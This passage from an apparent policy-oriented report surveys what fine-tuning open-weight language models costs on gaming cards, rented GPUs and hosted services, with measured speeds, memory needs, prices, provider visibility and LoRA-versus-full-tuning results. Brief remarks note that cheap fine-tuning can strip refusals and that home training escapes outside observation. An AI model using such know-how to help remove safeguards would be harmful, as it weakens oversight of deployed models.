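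Large batches keep the GPU computing during the transfers but leave fewer updates in a short run. Wu and colleagues used 73,728 tokens per batch on the H800, which would give the standard job only 69 updates. The batch size that Dettmers and colleagues used for Guanaco would give it 625. Transferring a 27B model's weights three times per update would take about 12 seconds on the H800's link, so with the smaller batch the standard job would last at least two hours, compared with one hour at the published speed. The RTX 3090 would lose little speed, because its slower arithmetic takes longer than the transfers even with the smaller batch.

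### What one GPU can fully fine-tune

The table shows measured speeds for full fine-tuning and how long the standard job would take at each speed. LLMQ is software by Schultheis and Alistarh, who did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

| Model | GPUs | System | Host memory | Tokens per second | Standard job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | one RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | LLMQ | about 54 GB | 1,400 | 1.0 h |
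| 7B | one RTX 3090 (24 GB) | MegaTrain | 57 GB | 768 | 1.9 h |
| 14B | one RTX 3090 | MegaTrain | 104 GB | 341 | 4.2 h |
| 14B | one RTX 4090 (24 GB) | LLMQ | not given | 2,000 | 43 min |
| 27B | one RTX 3090 | LazyTrain | 215 GB | 174 | 8.2 h |
| 27B | one H800 (80 GB) | LazyTrain | 362 GB | 1,361 | 1.0 h |
| 32B | four RTX 4090s | LLMQ | not given | 3,400 | 25 min |
| 65B | eight RTX 3090s | LOMO | not given | 39 | 36 h |

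LLMQ's times are the most optimistic. Schultheis and Alistarh measured speed with 500,000 tokens per update, and at that batch size the standard job has only ten updates. More frequent updates would slow training.

Their 7B result is still the best evidence for full fine-tuning on an ordinary gaming computer. On the 16 GB card, their basic program could train a 0.5B model but ran out of memory at 1.5B. They then recomputed activations and stored Adam's averages in 16 bits. They moved these averages, the 16-bit weights, the saved activations and finally the gradients to host memory. They also split the calculation of the output probabilities into pieces, because these probabilities use a lot of memory in large batches. With these measures, the GPU holds only two layers at a time, one in use and one in transit. The 54 GB of host memory is about what they expect a high-end gaming PC to have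 available.

Storing weights only in 16 bits risks losing small updates. LLMQ uses stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Updates that would be lost by always rounding to the nearest value then change the weight some of the time, so the result is correct on average.

The 8-bit arithmetic didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five times each with 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Without worked examples in the prompt, the original model solved 6.0% of the problems. The tuned models averaged 36.6% with 8-bit and 35.7% with 16-bit, a difference within the spread between runs.

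### The 27B model on one RTX 3090

Wu and colleagues' LazyTrain keeps MegaTrain's layer streaming but handles activations differently. MegaTrain saves them every fourth layer. For each point between two layers, LazyTrain decides whether to keep the activations on the GPU, move them to host memory or a solid-state drive (SSD), or discard and recompute them. Before training, an optimization program searches for the combination that requires the least recomputation and waiting within the memory limits. For the H800 run, it chose to keep activations on the GPU at 30 points, move them to host memory at 21 and to the SSD at one, and recompute them at 13.

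On the H800, this raised the speed for Qwen3.6-27B from 1,076 to 1,361 tokens per second. With the search switched off, the speed was 1,195, so the search accounts for more than half of the gain. On the RTX 3090, the speed rose from 140 to 174 tokens per second, and the largest possible batch grew from one example to two.

In the H800 run, Wu and colleagues trained the 27B model on 276,499 mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. At the published speed, this would have taken about 58 hours. The tuned model answered 95.42% of the evaluation problems correctly. However, Wu and colleagues used the same problems to monitor training and give no score for the untuned model, so it is unclear how much the model learned.

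The RTX 3090 result is less certain. Wu and colleagues don't give the sequence length or a training time for that card, and the only accuracy score they identify for LazyTrain at 27B comes from the H800. That run would take about 19 days at 174 tokens per second. Their MegaTrain figures for 3B to 14B models on the RTX 3090 match those of Yuan and colleagues to the last digit, so Wu and colleagues probably copied the figures instead of repeating the tests. The speedup over MegaTrain is 1.23 or 1.24 in all eight comparisons, which is surprisingly uniform across two different cards and four model sizes.

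The host memory figure is the most doubtful. Wu and colleagues count 23.7 billion trainable parameters in the 27B model. At 12 bytes each, these need 284 GB, but the table lists 215 GB for the RTX 3090. The H800 run of the same model took 362 GB. MegaTrain shows the same gap at 7B, with 57 GB on the RTX 3090 and 96 GB on the H800. Either the RTX 3090 runs stored part of the training state in fewer bits, or the measurements missed some of the memory. For repeating the 27B run, 362 GB is the safer figure to plan for.

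A workstation with 251 GB of main memory, like the one Yuan and colleagues used, could hold 215 GB but not 362 GB.

### A 120B model on one H200

Yuan and colleagues report training OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on a single H200, with 141 GB of GPU memory and 1.5 TB of host memory. The model has 116.5 billion parameters, so its training state takes about 1.4 TB, which almost fills the host memory.

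Yuan and colleagues call this "full precision" training, although only Adam's averages are in 32 bits. The weights and gradients are in bfloat16, and 12 bytes per parameter is too little to include a 32-bit master copy. The lower precision seems to have done no harm at 7B and 14B, where the tuned models scored 88.99% and 92.52% on held-out mathematics problems, about the same as with older systems. For the 120B model, they published no accuracy score or training time and show the speed only as a point on a chart, so the result shows only that the model fits.

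GPT-OSS-120B is also awkward to train with layer streaming. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the GPU still has to receive the whole layer, but it does much less arithmetic per token than in an ordinary model of that size. It therefore needs a much larger batch for the computation to last as long as the transfers. Wu and colleagues planned a run of this model but did not carry it out. With 32 examples per batch and a link of 12 GB per second, the GPU would spend 31 seconds of every step waiting for weights and gradients.

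MegaTrain's speed advantage over older offloading software varies widely. With a 14B model, it was 1.84 times as fast as the widely used ZeRO-3 Offload on a GH200 and 12.2 times as fast on an A100. ZeRO-3 Offload ran at only 10 TFLOPS on the A100, whereas Wu and colleagues reached 93 TFLOPS with it on an H800. The H800 is faster, but not nine times as fast, so the A100 result probably reflects that machine or its settings more than the difference between the two methods.

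### Adapters for a 671B model

Full fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 TB of memory. LoRA needs little more than the memory for the frozen weights, which take up 1.34 TB in 16 bits. Colossal-AI, a library for training on many GPUs, required 24 H100s for LoRA on this model in 2025, according to its developers. Those GPUs have 1.92 TB of memory in total.

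KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes a run that used about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of host memory. The run processed 40 tokens per second. At that speed, the standard job would take 35 hours.

KTransformers computes the experts on the main processor, directly from host memory, and uses the GPUs for the attention parts of the model, which are relatively small. This avoids moving 1.3 TB of weights over the link to the GPUs. A training step in the test consisted of 16 batches of 512 tokens and took 203 seconds. Streaming the weights at 26 GB per second, once forward and once backward for each batch, would take about 27 minutes per step.

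The main processor has to be fast for this to work. KVCache-AI used an Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C, a server processor with special instructions for matrix arithmetic, and measured about 18 TFLOPS on the experts. At that rate, the experts account for roughly 50 of the 203 seconds, and KVCache-AI doesn't break down the rest.

The page advertises fine-tuning on "2–4 RTX 4090 GPUs" and describes them as 24 GB cards. Two cards have 48 GB, well short of the 70 GB the run used, and three have 72 GB, which leaves almost nothing to spare. The evaluation used two RTX 4090s with 48 GB each. NVIDIA sells the RTX 4090 only with 24 GB, so these were probably modified. Four standard cards have the same total memory and might work, but the published evaluation doesn't include them.

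Other details make the result hard to reproduce exactly. KVCache-AI lists two speeds for the same 14B model, 530 and 228 tokens per second, without explaining the difference. The program also stores a second, transposed copy of the expert weights to speed up the backward pass. In 16 bits, two copies would take about 2.6 TB, twice the reported memory. The program supports 8-bit weights, and two 8-bit copies would fit in the reported memory, but the comparison table describes the training as 16-bit.

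Fine-tuning raised DeepSeek-V3's score on multiple-choice questions from AfriMed-QA, a medical dataset, from 58% to 79%, and the 14B DeepSeek-V2-Lite's from 6% to 48%. The smaller model may have scored so low at first because it was not answering in the expected format. In a test of writing in a particular translated style, the two tuned models scored 37.0 and 35.4 on a measure of word overlap with reference texts. The larger model was clearly worth the extra hardware for the medical questions, but hardly for the style task. KVCache-AI presents these tests as evidence that the system works, and notes that most of them used a single dataset with at most 20,000 examples.

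### Unified memory and SSDs

A desktop with unified memory, such as NVIDIA's DGX Spark, can train a 7B model without offloading. Schultheis and Alistarh measured 2,400 tokens per second for full fine-tuning with 8-bit arithmetic and 1,700 with 16-bit. At the higher speed, the standard job would take 36 minutes. NVIDIA and HP, which sells its own version of the machine, provided hardware for the project, but the researchers wrote the software and ran the tests themselves.

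The Spark was faster than the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, at 1,400 tokens per second, and slower than the RTX 4090, at 4,300. The Spark's memory bandwidth is about 300 GB per second, less than the RTX 5060 Ti's 448. A gaming card can fetch weights from host memory in advance and then work on them in its own faster memory, but the Spark has no faster memory to move them to.

Its advantage is therefore its capacity, which leaves ample room for a 70B model in 4 bits. Schultheis and Alistarh tested nothing larger than 7B on this machine. If speed fell in proportion to model size, the 7B model's 16-bit speed implies that adapter training for a 70B model would run at about 170 tokens per second and finish the standard job in a little over eight hours.

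SSDs offer much more space than host memory, but they are too slow to replace it in full fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues measured 2.8 GB per second for reading and 3.4 for writing. Adam's averages for a 120B model take 960 GB, and the program has to read and rewrite all of them at every update, which takes more than ten minutes at those speeds.

Ratel, which Liao and colleagues presented in 2025, does use SSDs, and they describe it in their paper's title as fine-tuning a 100B model on a consumer GPU. Yuan and colleagues ran its published code on a GH200 and got 10.9 TFLOPS with a 32B model, compared with over 250 for MegaTrain. Ratel's speed works out to about 55 tokens per second, or 26 hours for the standard job. They suspect that the SSDs slowed it down. However, the 7B model ran at only 2 TFLOPS, slower than the 32B model, so there may have been a problem with the setup. The test isn't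 a reliable measure of Ratel's best speed, because it was run by a competitor on unfamiliar hardware.

### The growth of open-weight models

Fine-tuning a model of a given size now takes less hardware, but the largest open-weight models have grown. DeepSeek-V3 has about ten times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA model of early 2023, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. The table shows the memory needed for the weights or training state, excluding activations, adapters and buffers.

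| Model | Parameters | LoRA, 4-bit weights | LoRA, 16-bit weights | Full fine-tuning with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 14 GB | 54 GB | 324 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65B | 33 GB | 130 GB | 780 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 58 GB | 233 GB | 1.4 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 336 GB | 1.3 TB | 8.1 TB |
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000B | 500 GB | 2 TB | 12 TB |

In May 2023, one 48 GB workstation card was enough to train adapters for the largest LLaMA model. The same method would need more than ten such cards for Kimi K2. With the KTransformers approach, two cards might be enough, but the computer would need about 2 TB of host memory, far more than a desktop can hold. One person could own a server with that much memory, but the price of memory makes it expensive.

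One gaming card can fully fine-tune models of up to about 14B if the computer has enough host memory. A 7B model needs about 54 GB with LLMQ, and a 14B model needs up to 180 GB at 12 bytes per parameter. A 27B model can be trained with adapters on a single card, but full fine-tuning needs a workstation with some 300 to 400 GB of host memory. At 120B, the 4-bit weights fit in a DGX Spark or in an ordinary desktop's host memory, so adapter training should be possible on a machine that an individual might own. However, there is no measured run of this kind for any of the systems described here.

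## What a fine-tuning run costs and who can carry one out

Answer.AI built its two-card system to save money. In March 2024, *You can now train a 70b language model at home* put the price of a machine with four H100s at about $150,000 and a desktop with two RTX 4090s at under $10,000. Second-hand parts could cut the desktop's price by more than half. Renting two RTX 3090s cost about $0.60 an hour.

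Since then, graphics cards and memory have become much more expensive to buy, but renting is still cheap. Hosted services can also do the training, often for a few dollars per run.

### Buying a machine

The RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, went on sale in early 2025 at $1,999. Kundu's *A $5,000 RTX 5090?* puts most versions at $2,500 to $3,500 around the start of 2026. By about September 2026, the cheapest one in the United States cost $4,999, up from $2,250 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) gives a lowest German price of more than €5,200, about 2.5 times NVIDIA's list price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months.

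Two RTX 5090s alone now cost about $10,000, as much as Answer.AI's entire desktop did in 2024. They have 64 GB of memory, compared with 48 GB on that desktop's GPUs. Fine-tuning a 7B model doesn't require such an expensive card, because QLoRA training can fit in 8 GB of memory.

Kundu blames AI data centres, whose demand for high-bandwidth memory has also raised the price of ordinary memory. He expected the increases to affect only the newest cards, leaving older ones such as the RTX 3090 relatively affordable.

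The price of host memory has risen even faster than that of graphics cards. Tom's Hardware reports an increase of 500% in 12 months, so the same memory costs six times as much. The increase affects the newest training methods most, because they rely on host memory. If server memory rose from $5 to $30 per gigabyte, the 362 GB used for full fine-tuning of a 27B model on an H800 would have risen from about $1,800 to $10,900, and the 1.3 TB used to train adapters for DeepSeek-V3 from $6,500 to $39,000. These prices are illustrative, but Kundu writes that some high-end server memory kits already cost more than luxury SUVs.

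Offloading to host memory at $30 per gigabyte would still save money, because memory on a $5,000 RTX 5090 works out to $156 per gigabyte, but a machine that relies on host memory is no longer cheap.

People who already own a suitable computer pay only for electricity. Two RTX 3090s draw about 700 watts at full power. The longest estimate for the standard job with a 70B model, based on Llama 3 training on similar cards, is 42 hours, which would use about 30 kilowatt-hours.

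### Renting by the hour

Rental prices, by contrast, seem to have fallen. In March 2023, the Stanford team put the price of training Alpaca on rented A100s at less than $100. In July 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), published on the cloud company Beam's site, listed Beam's price for an A100 as $1.30 an hour. At that rate, Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours would cost $31, though one company's advertised price isn't a market average. The $5,000 price of an RTX 5090 would rent one of Beam's A100s continuously for 160 days.

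Renters did not have to buy the hardware, which cost about $120,000 for the eight cards used to fine-tune Alpaca. A small job took little computing time even on the largest models of 2022. The standard job for Meta's OPT-175B would have cost about $100 at the Stanford team's price, but the renter would have had to find at least 70 connected cards for about 20 minutes and someone who knew how to split the model among them.

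Renting the minimum hardware can cost more than renting faster cards. Eight RTX 3090s using LOMO would take 36 hours to run the standard job with full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B, which comes to $86 at $0.30 per card-hour. Eight H100s could do the same job with a 70B model in half an hour, so they would be cheaper at any rate below about $21 per card-hour. Methods that fit a model onto small cards mainly help people who own such cards or can't rent anything larger.

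LoRA training of DeepSeek-V3 still takes about 24 H100s if the weights have to stay in GPU memory. Runpod, which rents out GPUs, advises customers to test their settings on a smaller model and a single GPU first, because a mistake that costs a few dollars there costs far more on 24 H100s.

### Paying by the token

Customers of a hosted training service don't have to obtain or set up the training hardware themselves. The AI company Thinking Machines launched such a service, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers write a program that sends training examples to Tinker, and the company runs the computation on its own GPUs. On 12 December, Thinking Machines opened Tinker to everyone and added the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. From then on, someone with an ordinary laptop and an internet connection could train an adapter for Kimi K2, whose 16-bit weights take up 2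 TB.

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, which keeps the price low. Each customer needs a separate small adapter, but the frozen weights are the same for everyone, so many customers can share one copy in GPU memory and split the cost of that memory.

The table shows the estimated cost of the standard job with adapter training. The hosted prices come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, as listed in autumn 2026.

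| Model | Cards to buy | Renting | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B to 8B | one gaming card, up to $5,000 | $0.50 to $1 | $2.25 (Qwen3-8B) |
| 65B to 70B | two RTX 5090s, $10,000 | $10 to $31 | not offered |
| 117B | not known | not known | $3.77 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| 671B | 24 H100s, $960,000 at 2024 prices | over $31 per hour | $19.04 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The lower rental figure for an 8B model uses Huynh's assumption that an A100 processes 14 million tokens an hour. He calls this conservative, but it is about twice the speed that Obozov and colleagues measured with Unsloth on an H100, a faster card. At their speed, the job would cost about $1. For 65B to 70B models, the range assumes that one A100 takes between eight hours and a day, based on the training time reported in the QLoRA paper for a 48 GB card. Two rented RTX 3090s would cost $6 to $25 at the 2024 price, if they are about as fast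 as the A10Gs in the Llama 3 tutorial.

Tinker no longer offers a 70B model, because it retired its Llama models on 12 June 2026. It charges $4.10 per million tokens for the 27B model Qwen3.8, or $21 for the standard job. If the price rose in proportion to size, the same job on a 70B model of the same design would cost about $54.

Thinking Machines charges less than a fifth as much to train GPT-OSS-120B, which has 117 billion parameters, as to train the 27B model. Its prices depend on how many parameters a model uses for each token, and GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 5 billion. A model's total size determines how much memory it needs but is a poor guide to the price of a hosted run.

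Hosted training for the 671B model costs less than renting 24 cards for one hour, even at Beam's price for A100s, which are normally cheaper than H100s. Huynh recommends Tinker for very large mixture-of-experts models, although Beam competes with it. For smaller models, he recommends renting if the customer can keep the card busy at least 40% to 50% of the time. His own prices for an 8B model, $0.09 per million tokens rented and $0.40 hosted, imply a lower break-even point of about 23%.

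As of July 2026, new Tinker customers received $150 in free credit. That would cover the standard job on every model in the price list except the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3.1-Pro, where the job would cost $164. The models covered include several with about half a trillion parameters or more.

The price of hosted fine-tuning has been rising. In January 2026, Tinker charged $1.47 per million training tokens for the 32B Qwen3 model, according to a copy of its price list on SkillsMP. The smaller but newer 27B model now costs nearly three times as much. Huynh reports that training prices generally rose by about 10% on 17 July, which Thinking Machines attributed to the rising cost of computing. The price for GPT-OSS-120B rose by 42%.

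A real project also costs more than one clean pass over the data. Huynh cites a tutorial in which someone spent about $25 of credit training Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples. Four passes over that many 512-token examples would cost about $6 at the price he lists. Failed runs account for some of the difference, and longer examples or text generated for testing may account for the rest.

### What a provider can know

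Fine-tuning on a hosted service leaves records that fine-tuning at home doesn't. A Tinker customer needs an account, an access key and a way to pay, according to LLM Reference, a directory of AI models and services. The training examples pass through Thinking Machines' servers, and the company charges for storing finished adapters. It could therefore know who trained which model and on what data. Huynh says the company promises not to train its own models on customers' data. In July 2026 it was still building the audit trails that business customers often ask for.

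A company that rents out machines knows who paid for which GPUs and for how long. It has less reason to see the software and data, because the customer chooses them.

Both kinds of provider can set terms of use and close the accounts of customers who break them. Tinker can also prevent training on a particular model by not offering it. Its control ends when the customer downloads the adapter, which works with standard software on any suitable machine.

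When someone fine-tunes a model at home, the only outside record may be the download of the original model. Some developers, such as Meta with Llama, require users to accept conditions or share their details before downloading. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that just over 3.6% of downloads from Hugging Face involve such restrictions. Copies of restricted models also circulate, such as the copy of LLaMA that Alpaca-LoRA used.

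Home hardware mainly adds independence from providers, since cost was already a small obstacle for renters in 2023 and a hosted run now costs less than most video games. Someone who trains on their own cards needs no company's consent and is hard for anyone else to observe.

### Who publishes modified models

Public uploads give a rough idea of how many people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace which ones derived from which. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, many from independent developers. The true numbers are higher, because uploaders don't always record which model theirs derives from, and some modified models never appear online.

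Many uploads get few downloads. Longpre and colleagues kept only models with at least 200, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million then on the site. Among these, models from users without an organisation rose from 17% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 39% in 2025, while the companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. The figures include image generators, and many hobbyists make adapters that imitate an artistic style, so the shift is weaker evidence about language models than it seems.

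*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks only language models, found that 69% of the fine-tuned models and adapters newly published in February 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta's models accounted for 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Developers therefore switch to better or more convenient base models within a year or two, and a company that stops publishing weights won't necessarily reduce the amount of modification.

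Most of this activity probably involves small models. About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the 7B to 9B range alone accounts for a third. Download counts exaggerate the share of small models because automated tests download them repeatedly. Even so, the pattern fits what one gaming card can train. Lambert and Brand also write that 32B and 70B have been standard sizes for years because they suit popular hardware.

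A hobbyist with such a card can train small models at home and very large ones through a hosted service. Firms mostly own or rent machines for other reasons, such as keeping data private, training all the weights or running many jobs. Many adapters have been published, but not necessarily many good ones.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, looked for reusable adapters among the hundreds of thousands on Hugging Face. They chose Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most adapters, and kept 958 of them. Many of the adapters they excluded may have worked, since the filter also removed those that lacked licence information or were made for other kinds of task.

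In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) ran two basic checks on a random sample of 80 public adapters: whether each matched the base model named on its page, and whether it changed that model's weights by more than a minimal amount. Only six passed both checks. Among the adapters that loaded, 66% had a mismatched base model. In a separate set, one adapter labelled as improving programming barely changed the model, and another labelled as being for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3.

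These checks may be too strict as a test of skill. A mislabelled adapter can work well on the right model, and the minimum change is somewhat arbitrary. Aharon and colleagues say that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same results for their candidates, but one of the four adapters they accepted measures 1.07, so a threshold of 1.5 would have excluded it. Passing the checks didn't guarantee a useful adapter. In six tests of the accepted adapters, three scores fell, and the only gain the researchers describe as clear was one percentage point on 500 mathematics problems, which could be chance.

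### Data, settings and evaluation

Starting a run takes little skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that turning on LoRA in standard software takes two extra commands. Getting a good result takes more knowledge or more attempts.

In *ALTO*, Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with up to 165 combinations of learning rate, batch size and adapter size. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the best settings gave 42.8% correct answers for one 7B to 8B model and 73.9% for another. The median settings gave 4% and 31%, and the worst often gave 0%. A 32B model trained on pairs of better and worse answers could tell the two apart with an accuracy of about 53% to nearly 80%, depending on the settings. A careful beginner would probably do better than the median, because a broad search includes settings that the software's documentation warns against.

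Zuo and colleagues argue that most organisations lack the expertise to train adapters on their own. They propose a system for training services, so they have an interest in making this claim, and their own results suggest that money can replace some of that expertise. If every attempt were a standard job, trying all 165 settings on an 8B model would cost about $370 on Tinker, or roughly $80 to $165 on rented cards. Stopping unpromising runs early, as their system does, would reduce the cost. The same search with a 70B model would cost about $1,700 to $5,100 on one rented A100. Settings that work well for one task may not suit the next.

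Cheap hardware can also limit the choice of batch size. Zuo and colleagues got the best results with batches of 16 examples or fewer, and results got worse above 32. The run that streamed a 27B model's weights from host memory used the equivalent of 144 standard examples per batch to keep the GPU busy. That run trained every weight, so the batch-size finding may not apply to it, but anyone who trains adapters by streaming could have to choose between speed and quality.

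The cost of training data depends on who can produce it. *Alpaca*'s 52,000 examples cost less than $500 because another language model wrote them. Specialised tasks may need people to produce the data. *What Transfers Under Source Shift?* (2026) trained QLoRA adapters to classify companies' statements about climate change, using 800 labelled examples for training and 200 for choosing the best version. If an expert spent two minutes on each of the 1,000 examples, labelling them would take 33 hours and cost about $830 at $25 an hour, the rate Longpre and colleagues paid their annotators. Training an 8B model on Tinker for five passes over the 800 training examples would cost about $1.

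Searching for good settings requires a way to recognise the best result. GSM8K has correct answers, but the other two datasets that Zuo and colleagues used for this kind of training don't. For those, they had to judge each adapter by how well it predicted held-out text, which doesn't directly show whether a model has become more useful. Experienced researchers make mistakes here too. According to Aharon and colleagues, many published studies of combined adapters choose their settings on the same data used for the final score, which makes the results look better than they are.

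## What low-cost fine-tuning can and cannot change in a model

Training an adapter for an 8B model on 10,000 examples costs a few dollars at most. Whether that is enough depends on the goal. Some people want to change the model's behaviour, such as giving it another tone, a fixed answer format or fewer refusals, and the model already has the abilities this requires. Others want it to do one narrow task better, such as writing short Python functions. The most demanding goal is to add new knowledge or make the model more capable in general. Published runs range from about ten million tokens for a change of behaviour to many billions for new knowledge.

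The boundaries are unclear in practice. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's large gain on medical questions may come partly from answering in the expected format, which is a change in behaviour.

### Behaviour and style

Fine-tuning needs the least data when it changes a model's behaviour. Fewer than 10,000 examples were enough to turn LLaMA models into the Guanaco chatbots. The examples mainly had to show the models how to answer, because they had already learned language and facts in pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text.

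*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If that is right, a little more training can bring back an ability that seemed to be gone, and removing a behaviour takes about as little training as adding one.

LoRA is often enough for such changes. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations and language tasks. Even small adapters matched full fine-tuning on chat quality, school mathematics and the MMLU knowledge test. They also cite Ivison and colleagues (2023), who used the same data but found QLoRA worse than full fine-tuning at 7B, 13B and 70B. QLoRA's 4-bit weights or the settings could explain the disagreement. The 70B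 result is some useful evidence because few groups have paid for full fine-tuning at that size.

The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, but fits the training examples less closely. Someone who wants to change only a model's tone may therefore prefer LoRA, even if they have the hardware for full fine-tuning.

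### Programming and mathematics

The methods differ more clearly on specialised subjects. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two kinds of data. One was questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, used for up to 16 passes. The other was up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They put adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256 on every layer and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

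They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and mathematics with GSM8K. The table compares the peak scores they reported for full fine-tuning and for the largest adapter.

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |
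| Python code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |

The largest adapters matched full fine-tuning when trained on question-and-answer pairs. Smaller adapters, which are more common, did much worse at programming. After four passes through the training data, a rank 16 adapter scored 35.8% and a rank 64 adapter scored 41.7%. In mathematics, the rank 64 adapter reached 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that word problems in English are closer than programming to what the model had already seen.

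With ordinary text, full fine-tuning stayed ahead, and its lead grew with the amount of data. After 4 billion tokens it scored 21.8% on HumanEval, almost as high as the largest adapter scored after 20 billion. Each score comes from a single trained model, and a four-point difference on HumanEval is only six or seven problems. The nine-point gap in mathematics is harder to attribute to chance because that test has 1,319 problems.

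A rank-r adapter can only make changes of rank r or lower to a weight matrix. For the Python training, Biderman and colleagues needed a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter to account for 90% of the variation in the changes made by full fine-tuning. They point out that a good low-rank solution might still exist, even if full fine-tuning doesn't normally find it.

Full fine-tuning on code also weakened the model's other abilities more than adapter training did. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully tuned model averaged 54.5% after 20 billion tokens of Python, compared with 61.7% for the largest adapter. After the mathematics training, the two scored almost the same.

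### When an adapter is large enough

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, looks for the conditions under which LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. The company sells adapter training, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The paper compares full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using a search for the best learning rate in each case. The models made one pass over a set of instructions or a set of reasoning examples. The paper measures how well they predicted text, instead of scoring their answers on a test.

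High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The researchers conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the adapters have enough capacity for the information in the training data and cover all layers, especially the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which hold most of the parameters.

To estimate roughly how much an adapter can store, Thinking Machines Lab assumes that it holds 2 bits per parameter and that each token of training text contains about 1 bit to memorise. On these assumptions, the training text for the standard job contains about 5 million bits. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, could hold all of it, since for Llama 3.1 8B such an adapter has 3 million parameters and can store 6 million bits. Twenty billion tokens of Python would need 10 billion parameters, more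 than Llama 2 7B has.

The estimate doesn't explain all of Biderman and colleagues' results. A rank-64 adapter on Llama 2 7B has about 160 million parameters, over four times the capacity that the programming questions should need, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning. The choice of measure may matter, because a small difference in how well a model predicts text can lead to a large difference in the share of its programs that work.

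Other evidence points to a small remaining gap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison with 10 to 20 runs per method, in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Some researchers who had earlier reported equal performance chose the best version of each model using the same data they used for its final score. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to use packaged software to repeat the experiments behind the more favourable result.

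*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity directly by training adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carries 11 bits. A model can predict these tokens better than chance only by memorising them. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. An adapter on the attention matrices alone stored 2.03 bits per parameter, about a third less than one of similar size on the MLP blocks.

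Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, so the 2-bit assumption looks reasonable, at least for small models. But the measurements on the tiny model took 256,000 training steps, while the standard job has 625 steps of 16 examples each. An ordinary run is therefore likely to leave much of an adapter's capacity unused.

A high rank also uses up part of the memory that LoRA saves. At rank 256, the adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion parameters, which take 8.4 GB at 12 bytes each. This fits on a 24 GB card alongside 4-bit model weights, but not alongside 16-bit ones. For LLaMA 65B, a rank-256 adapter would take about 38 GB, more than the 4-bit model, so a 48 GB card would be too small without offloading.

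LoRA reduces memory use more than computing time. It doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, which cuts the arithmetic per token by almost a third, but software doesn't always run faster as a result. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. LoRA was also slightly slower in the torchtune speeds for Qwen3 8B on an H100.

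An adapter may also need more training steps. In one test in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a 0.6B model learned to reason many steps ahead without writing the steps down. Adapters matched full fine-tuning with 5% to 15% less computation but 13% to 56% more training steps. Each figure comes from one run.

### New knowledge

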